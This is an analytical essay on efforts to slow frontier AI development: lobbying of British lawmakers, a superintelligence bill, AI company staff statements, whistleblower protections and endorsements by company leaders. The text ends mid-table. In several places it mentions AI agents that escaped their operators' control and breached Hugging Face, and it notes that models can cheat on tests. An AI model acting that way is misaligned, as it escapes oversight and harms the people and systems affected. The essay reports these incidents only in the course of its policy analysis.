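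Messages about extinction did badly when Social Change Lab and Trippenbach and colleagues tested them on the public. Those participants read a short text, whereas a lawmaker's briefing lasts most of an hour and allows questions. Soares's Harvard talk also had the most effect on people new to the subject, as most British lawmakers were.

García Martínez drew several other lessons from 140 first briefings:

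- **Offer something to do.** One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps early.
- **Tell every party the same thing.** Party mattered less than whether a lawmaker had studied computing, had worked on a problem such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry.
- **Make the argument easy to repeat.** Lawmakers have to defend their signature to constituents and colleagues in their own words.
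- **Decide in advance what to concede.** A campaigner for carbon pricing who would accept either a tax or a trading scheme can win over more people than one who insists on the better of the two.
- **Admit ignorance.** Lawmakers meet confident people all day, and she thinks they put more trust in someone who says how sure she is.

These are one advocate's impressions, but she takes care not to rely on compliments. Parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks at whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event.

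### What the numbers mean

According to lgonza and a co-author, 125 lawmakers had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By their count, the campaign had taken 16 months and more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About three people did the briefing, in an organisation that grew from 9 to 15 people.

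Three people working for 16 months make four staff-years, so ControlAI collected about 31 signatures per staff-year. Counting everyone in the organisation lowers this to between 6 and 10. The figure of 31 is too high because the briefers depended on colleagues who dealt with the press and built the email tools. Some of those colleagues were working on other countries, though, so counting all of them gives a figure that is too low. García Martínez also held her first briefings in September 2024, three months before lgonza starts counting, and a 20-month campaign would reduce the 31 to 25.

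About 48.5 percent of the people briefed who did not already support the campaign then took the step asked of them. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the 125 signatories signed by email or before their briefing began.

The rate also covers only people who agreed to meet. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group began by contacting every British lawmaker. There are about 1,700 of them, including the devolved legislatures, so 140 first briefings reached roughly one in twelve. Those who accepted were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored several emails, so ControlAI can't expect to convert half of the remaining 1,500.

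ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with directly producing only 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Some MPs may also have accepted a briefing more readily because constituents had written to them.

### Did support begin to spread by itself?

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. The number then rose steadily with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that, she says, it grew faster and with less effort, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs could see that people they trusted had already signed. ControlAI was hoping for this effect. It asks for public signatures, not just private agreement, to create common knowledge of the risk.

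The published totals support part of this account. By mid-May 2025, about a third of the 70 or so lawmakers briefed had signed, or roughly 24 at four a month. The number of signatories passed 100 around December, so ControlAI had gained about 11 a month since May while holding fewer first briefings each month than before. If ControlAI calculated its early and later conversion rates in the same way, the rate for the second 70 briefings must have been close to two in three.

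Growth in signatories sped up in the second half of 2025, then slowed. Between December and early May, ControlAI added about 25 signatories, or five a month. It may have already reached the most receptive people, or its staff may have been busy with the legislation that came next.

Even the burst has other possible explanations. García Martínez had become better at briefing, and constituents sent most of their emails in the second half of 2025. García Martínez also concedes that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt existing law, and that rapid progress was making AI feel more immediate. If colleagues were persuading each other, new signatories should share a committee or a wing of a party with earlier ones more often than if the news was persuading them. ControlAI could check this from its own records.

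### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it "at or near the top" for the speed of recruiting parliamentarians. Three of the eight also asked national politicians to back a specific demand. The table uses the comparison's staff figures to work out a rate for each.

| Campaign | What lawmakers signed | Signatures a year | Per year of parliamentary staff time | Per year of all staff time |
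|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement asking for binding AI regulation | 94 | 31 | 6–10 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Support for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 22–45 | 3 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | A call for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 17–29 | 15–22 |
| The Big Ask, 2005–06 | A motion supporting a climate bill | 275 | 14–27 | 2 |

ControlAI does well here, but it isn't clearly ahead. The Big Ask gathered its 412 signatures within 18 months, but the original comparison spreads them over the three and a half years until the Climate Change Act passed, which makes the campaign look slower. All the signatories of the Big Ask and the People's Pledge were MPs, while only about 46 of ControlAI's were. Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained about 35 signatories a year and the People's Pledge 87.

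The other five campaigns are hard to compare. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network asks MPs to affiliate with broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who organised their own open letters.

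ControlAI deserves some extra credit for starting with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts in Parliament. Climate campaigners in 2020 addressed MPs who had already declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge began with most of the public on its side. However, the people who wrote the comparison have close ties to ControlAI, and they chose which campaigns to include and how to rate the difficulty of each request. They rate the difficulty of ControlAI's request as high, although its statement names no bill and leaves the content of the regulation open. More seriously, they rank campaigns by signatures, even though they acknowledge that the People's Pledge contributed to constitutional change, which ControlAI has not done.

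### From signatures to an amendment

In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. A peer quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026) urged the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister answered that there was "considerable debate" about when such systems might arrive, and pointed to up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had given a similar answer for the government two months earlier, so the debate did not visibly change the government's position.

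In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers give themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency would require that an important computer network had been breached, that an AI system had helped to cause the breach, and that there was a risk of catastrophe. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

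NC12 would not slow AI development much, even if it became law. It covers systems available to large numbers of people in Britain or to essential services, so it would leave out a model that a company was still training or using only internally. It would not cover OpenAI's escaped agents, for example.

The House of Commons debated the amendment, NC12, on June 16 along with many others. Another Labour MP spoke in favour of last-resort powers, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. But Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that MPs voted on only three amendments, which did not include NC12. The Commons then passed the bill without NC12.

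The idea has lasted longer than the amendment. In July, parliamentarians complained that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). By September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among ten gaps in AI regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Chris Bloore, one of the committee's 11 members, had co-sponsored NC12.

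### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced a much stronger measure on September 8. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence.

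The bill would reach well short of such a system, by restricting three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources.** The main suppliers of compute would have to record who uses it, how much and for what.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
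- **Accelerants.** Nobody could work towards AI systems that do AI research with substantial autonomy.

The bill treats deliberate work to improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, so a developer could commit a crime by training a model to be better at hacking than its last one. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Strict enforcement would stop much frontier development in Britain, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. But Google could move the work to California, so the bill would also oblige the government to seek an international ban.

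Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This is the best evidence that signatures on the original statement reflected commitment. If all 70 came from the 93 at Westminster who had signed it, three-quarters of that group had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. If some were new, the share was lower, but the campaign was still gaining supporters.

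The government had already refused to support the bill, though it left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on November 13, but a backbencher's bill rarely gets much further without the government's help. The bill had not become law by early December.

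Ministers have nevertheless begun to talk differently. On November 19 Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who co-sponsored NC12, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

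It is hard to know how much of this ControlAI caused. It helped write the amendment and drafted the bill, so neither would probably exist in its present form without it. Burnham's warning has a more obvious explanation, which is that during the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute all reported agents doing things their operators had not intended. The AI minister described these incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February, but that was under Burnham's predecessor. Its earlier work may still have mattered, because when the incidents happened there were already MPs who understood them and a bill ready to introduce.

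### Canada and the United States

Britain has one major frontier laboratory and little of the world's compute, so even a strict British law would slow development less than an American one. ControlAI has begun to use the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, lgonza reports. That is about three times as many meetings per staff-year as in Britain, where two people attended most briefings. ControlAI says the Canadian work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The hearings let people who were already worried testify before Parliament, including two of ControlAI's own people and members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. It is too early to say whether the hearings changed Canadian policy.

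In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, also in about nine months. Congress has 535 voting members, so it had met about 3 percent of them. Aides are well worth briefing because they do much of the work on legislation, but they can't sponsor a bill. Basic information is evidently scarce in Washington too. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met at least five offices that were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and an official who asked for help explaining what a data centre is.

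It is unclear whether these briefings contributed to the recent American bills. Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had done so. Sanders and Casar announced their ban two months after the OpenAI incident.

### How often a signature becomes a vote

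British MPs risk very little by signing a statement, but voting against the government can lose them a promotion. On June 16, ministers opposed all three amendments, which lost by 255 votes to 77, 258 to 151 and 246 to 162. Even if all of the about 46 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement had voted for NC12, it would still have needed some 200 more votes. Bills like Sobel's face similar odds, and it is "very rare" for one to become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

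*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that policy on most of them had not changed after four years. The side defending existing policy has an advantage, and in AI that side is the industry. But the side with more money did not reliably win, which is encouraging for a group with 15 staff.

Experiments can isolate the effect of contacting a legislator, because researchers choose at random whom to contact and then compare votes. Two American experiments used the opinions of constituents:

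- Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave half the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.
- Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points.

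Professional lobbying did worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer) reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures, none of which found an effect. Information on its own can still work when the recipient can act alone. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Mayors who heard it were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

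A mayor can send letters that bring in money without asking anyone, whereas an MP who wants to restrain AI needs hundreds of colleagues to back a policy that would cost powerful companies a great deal. Party discipline is also much stronger in Britain than in American state legislatures, so ControlAI should probably expect smaller effects on votes than these experiments found. The results do suggest that ControlAI could improve its briefings by giving each MP an estimate of opinion in their own constituency, which a national poll doesn't measure.

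They also suggest that one minister can do more than many backbenchers, since a minister can add a clause to a government bill that already has a majority. ControlAI has briefed hardly anyone who can do that, while industry meets ministers regularly. Backbenchers are much easier to meet, and enough of them can make ministers pay attention, as they did in the Big Ask campaign. But nearly two-thirds of MPs backed that campaign, and only about 7 percent have signed ControlAI's statement.

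ControlAI could learn much more about its effect with little extra effort. It has never had time to brief every MP at once, so it could choose at random which MPs to approach first. Comparing the speeches, questions and votes of the MPs approached first with those of MPs still waiting would show what effect a briefing has beyond producing a signature.

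## Briefing and organising developers' staff

A legislator who wants to slow AI has to win over hundreds of colleagues. Engineers at an AI company have more direct influence, because the company can't start a training run without people who know how to do it. LinkedIn lists about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including salespeople and recruiters. Far fewer could carry out a frontier training run or work out why one had failed, and a new hire would take time to learn the company's systems.

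Staff also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. They see test results before the public does and use models that the company may never release. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep such models internal, regulators may depend on employees to learn what the models can do.

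### How an objection could delay a model

| What an employee does | How it could slow the company | What usually prevents that |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a plan | A manager orders more tests, and the project waits for the results | The manager disagrees, or the tests run while training continues |
| Refuses a task | The work waits until someone else takes it on | A colleague or an AI system does it |
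| Signs a public statement | Leaders or legislators see how many staff agree, and change a policy | Nobody with authority acts |
| Resigns | The team loses skill and has to recruit | The company hires a replacement, and a rival may hire the person who left |
| Informs an authority | An investigation makes the company fix a problem before going on | The authority can't order it to stop |

Questioning a plan takes little effort and is probably common, though outsiders rarely hear about it. An engineer who persuades a manager to test a model for two more weeks before training continues has slowed the company by two weeks without a law or campaign. But if the manager only postpones the release, researchers can start on the next model as planned.

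The effect of resignations depends on who resigns. Suppose a model takes six months to build and progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If 5 percent leave and the company doesn't replace them, the model will be about ten days late. It could be months late if that 5 percent includes everyone who can keep a huge training run from crashing. Signatories of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's pretraining systems lead and the technical lead for its pretraining data. Neither signature was a threat to stop work, but a few people in such jobs could probably cause a longer delay than hundreds of their colleagues.

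### Persuading researchers who aren't worried

Stein-Perlman listed advocacy to AI researchers separately from helping lab employees act together. The distinction is useful because researchers who doubt the danger need evidence, while those who already fear it may only need to know that others will act too.

The best evidence on persuading doubters predates the release of ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Opinions were split. Some sceptics thought that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Many assumed that companies, governments or society had the problem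 under control.

The conversations seem to have had some effect. Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of the interview. This is more encouraging than a survey taken an hour after a talk, like the one at Harvard. But there was no comparison group, people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked, and the new actions were not necessarily attempts to slow anything down. Of 55 people who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Their work on alignment would help with safety, but it would slow capabilities only if they gave up other work to do it.

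Gates and a colleague also asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three conferences, to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, especially a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They tended to dislike more philosophical work by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which was popular with people already worried about AI. They often complained that the material was speculative, dwelt on fears and lacked empirical evidence.

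With only 28 participants, the exact ranking means little. Gates's own talk did well, perhaps partly because the participants knew who was running the survey. Readers of the results also pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention extinction, so researchers may have liked them because they contained little to disagree with. The study didn't measure whether anyone became more worried. Still, its lesson about evidence is easier to apply now, because a campaigner can show a sceptical engineer what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face instead of making a philosophical argument about future systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts had had limited exposure to the arguments about AI risk.

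### What researchers think about risk and pace

Most AI researchers have not been especially worried about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in what they believe is the largest such survey. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. Some 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier poll.

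The 3 percent figure understates concern about losing control, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent. Someone can also take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in June and July 2024, long before this year's incidents.

Researchers in the 2023 survey differed widely on extinction risk. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but Kestin and Soares note that the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Researchers also disagreed about pace. About a third said they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and slightly more said the same of faster progress.

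These surveys mostly reached academics. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77 percent worked in academia or other research organisations. The staff of frontier companies appear to be more worried about rapid progress. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively, and 20 of their 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and they recruited ten of those through personal recommendations and a training programme for safety researchers. Although most interviewees agreed about the danger, they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" (limits that would trigger a big response if a company crossed them). Almost all favoured more transparency.

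Campaigners should therefore distinguish between groups of AI researchers. Persuading a sceptical professor could influence students and public debate but is unlikely to delay a training run. Persuading Anthropic's staff may add little, since many already worry about AI risk. The most useful people to persuade are probably sceptics at the companies whose leaders are least concerned.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

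For staff who are already worried, the best recent example of collective action is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They say society may need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival has slowed down.

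The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The site listed 1,171 by the following day, and the total later passed 1,300. Among the 1,171 were some of the most senior people in the industry:

- **Anthropic:** Amodei, the chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann.
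- **OpenAI:** the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen.
- **Google:** DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and the head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.
- **Elsewhere:** Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines.

Support varied a lot between companies. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 percent overall. These percentages are rough, because LinkedIn counts are inexact and some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind. Employees who didn't sign also didn't necessarily disagree. Still, the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping that staff will restrain the least cautious companies. Mowshowitz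 noticed that SpaceXAI was "conspicuously missing" from the prominent names.

### Why they did not ask for a slowdown

The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026), a CNN report, overstated their request by describing them as urging the government to slow AI down.

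The signatories asked for tools rather than a pause partly because a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so the tools have to come first. They also disagree about what to do with the tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. All three could sign a request for tools, but at least one of them would not have signed a request for a pause.

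Soares thought that the signatories had conceded too much to reach this agreement. He called the statement "softpedaling" and wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but expected that many people would not have signed it with the word "stop". I think he is right, but the compromise makes it hard to count the statement as support for slowing AI, because a government could spend five years developing verification methods, never use them, and still have done what the signatories asked.

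### What the signatures changed

Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that the industry may need to coordinate. Establishing that common knowledge may be the statement's main achievement. A researcher at Google who privately feared an uncontrolled acceleration could now see that OpenAI's chief scientist would say so publicly, and OpenAI's chief scientist could see that his counterparts at Meta and Anthropic would too. But none of them could tell from the statement whether the others would stop.

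The signatures also gave politicians something to cite. A week later Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked developers to set up a mutual pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which meant asking companies to do voluntarily what the staff had asked Washington to help with. The Trump administration had not moved. It told Axios "We can't pause" because China would not (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

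Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to rising concern among their researchers. At OpenAI, however, the timing fits the Hugging Face breach better. Axios reported on July 30 that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. When Mowshowitz wrote about the statement the day after it came out, he already knew of a partial halt from a podcast. OpenAI's staff may have helped make the pause longer or easier to defend, but they probably did not cause it.

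OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it was not a revolt either. Employees' signatures put little pressure on a chief executive who has also signed, as Amodei did. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they push the staff's own managers, and compared this one to the letters physicists signed against nuclear weapons, which had little effect. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that public signals from credible people are very useful because they give officials political cover to act. Both could be right, since cover helps only officials who already want to act.

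Several current employees of AI companies also endorsed a stronger measure in September, when Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not take the gamble. Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, had also signed the July statement. Speaking for himself and not for Google, he said he thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Far fewer people publicly backed the ban than the request for tools, as one would expect with a tougher demand that their employers did not endorse, though campaigners may also have asked fewer people.

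### What earlier staff protests won

| Protest | Who took part | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 percent | Drop a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees | Bring back Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within five days and most of the board left |
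| "Right to warn", 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to report and criticise risks | California later adopted part of it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 people by the second day | American support for tools to pace AI | Two companies endorsed it, but no slowdown followed directly |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The Google employees who objected made up about the same share of staff as the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories did at their own companies, and they got most of what they asked for. They had asked their own managers for something the managers could grant, and about a dozen people resigned. But the contract was a tiny part of Google's business, whereas a frontier model is central to the business of the company that trains it. The victory also did not last. The Pentagon continued the project with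 other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons.

The OpenAI revolt was much more powerful because almost everyone joined it and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so a board that refused to give in could have been left with an empty company. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put at risk. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it and had not said that it wanted to slow down, so the episode doesn't show that staff oppose safety. Workers who threatened to leave over a dangerous training run would have the same power only if nearly as many joined in, but in that case their shares would give them a reason not to.

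The 2024 letter was by far the smallest protest. Its 13 signatories, some of them anonymous, asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and to let staff go public if other channels failed. OpenAI had just faced an outcry over exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. The letter's demands were specific and easy to meet, and legislators could write them into law.

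### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, to the authorities. An engineer could therefore report that a large developer had broken its published safety plan, concealed a serious incident or misled the public about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that staff responsible for handling serious safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the company's response, and report to the board quarterly.

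The protection has several gaps:

- The danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Contractors get no protection, although companies often use them to test models.
- It is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.
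- The law does not explicitly protect going to the press.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the law bans confidentiality agreements that would stop employees speaking publicly. LawAI examines the provisions in more detail and finds that they protect only reports to authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee thinking of calling a journalist should assume the narrower reading is correct.

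Suppose an engineer at a company covered by SB 53 had wanted to warn the authorities about agents like OpenAI's before they broke out. She would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, and the actual breach did little damage. She would have had a stronger case if the company had broken its own safety plan, because any employee can report that. Even then, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its plans. A report might still lead to a delay if it embarrassed the company or gave legislators evidence for a stricter law.

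Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that in a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every frontier company employee who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more distrustful than their colleagues. Europe may offer a better route for reporting concerns, because the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblowing channel and, according to METR (2026), has been able to enforce the rules for the most powerful models since August 2026. An American employee would still have to check whether European law protected her from an American employer.

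### Money, selection and a promise to stop together

Pay gives staff a reason to continue development. If an engineer owns $5 million in company shares and a six-month delay would cut their value by a fifth, the delay would cost her $1 million, so she has an incentive to keep any concerns to herself. But someone who has already sold enough shares can afford to resign.

The companies' staff are also self-selected. People who think that building frontier AI is indefensible mostly don't apply, and many who do apply believe that careful people should be at the frontier. Worried staff who leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September, may be replaced by people who object less, while those who stay help to build what they fear. Either choice can be reasonable for an individual, but neither slows the company much.

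Acting together would change this. Stein-Perlman's collection of ideas includes Grace's proposal to help researchers who think their work could kill everyone coordinate on not doing it. One way would be a conditional pledge, in which researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for, say, three months only if a third of their colleagues at every frontier company promised the same. Until then, everyone would keep working, so nobody would give a rival an advantage. If enough people joined, all the companies would slow down at once, except any in China or elsewhere that the pledge did not reach.

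The pledge would need a trusted organisation to count the promises without revealing names, because a company that expected a strike could dismiss the organisers. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch, 267 signed anonymously, even though two of the main employers endorsed it. They may have just wanted privacy, but promising to stop work would be much riskier than signing. American law protects workers who strike over pay and conditions, but it is less clear whether it would protect a strike over what the company builds. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, a very different response from the one in 2018.

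### When AI does the research

Mowshowitz expects AI companies' employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to organise now. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. If AI systems did 80 percent of a company's research without supervision, a walkout by half the human researchers would cut output by only 10 percent. Companies would have a strong incentive to automate research to this degree. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of compute might do work that would otherwise take $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another expected companies to remove people from the process "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

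However, AI systems that can write code may still need people to decide what to build, check the results and notice when a model has cheated on a test. As long as they do, the remaining researchers may become harder to replace, because each one directs more work. A company that relies on 50 people to supervise the AI systems doing its research is more vulnerable to a walkout by those 50 than it was when 1,000 people did the research themselves. A small group of staff could therefore gain power while the rest lose it, but that power could disappear if AI systems learn to supervise each other.

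Even a company that hardly needed employees to do research would probably still have some who could see what its models were doing and tell the authorities. Their reports would matter more as fewer people knew what was happening inside the company. Legislators who want to preserve this check therefore have good reason to protect contractors as well as employees, and to give the officials who receive the reports the power to halt a training run.

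## Persuading company leaders

In 2022 Grace guessed that convincing about ten leaders of AI labs would be enough to slow AI noticeably. On September 12, 2026, leaders of the four biggest American developers all said that AI should advance more slowly. Their companies could delay their own training runs without waiting for a new law, so this was close to a test of her guess. If the agreement of a few leaders is enough, AI progress should have slowed afterwards.

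### From a resignation to four endorsements

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8. He wrote on X that day that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone this decade, and that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later.

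Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not call it fake, so his complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He was hard to dismiss as a salesman for powerful AI because, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

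Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday. He wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

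| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
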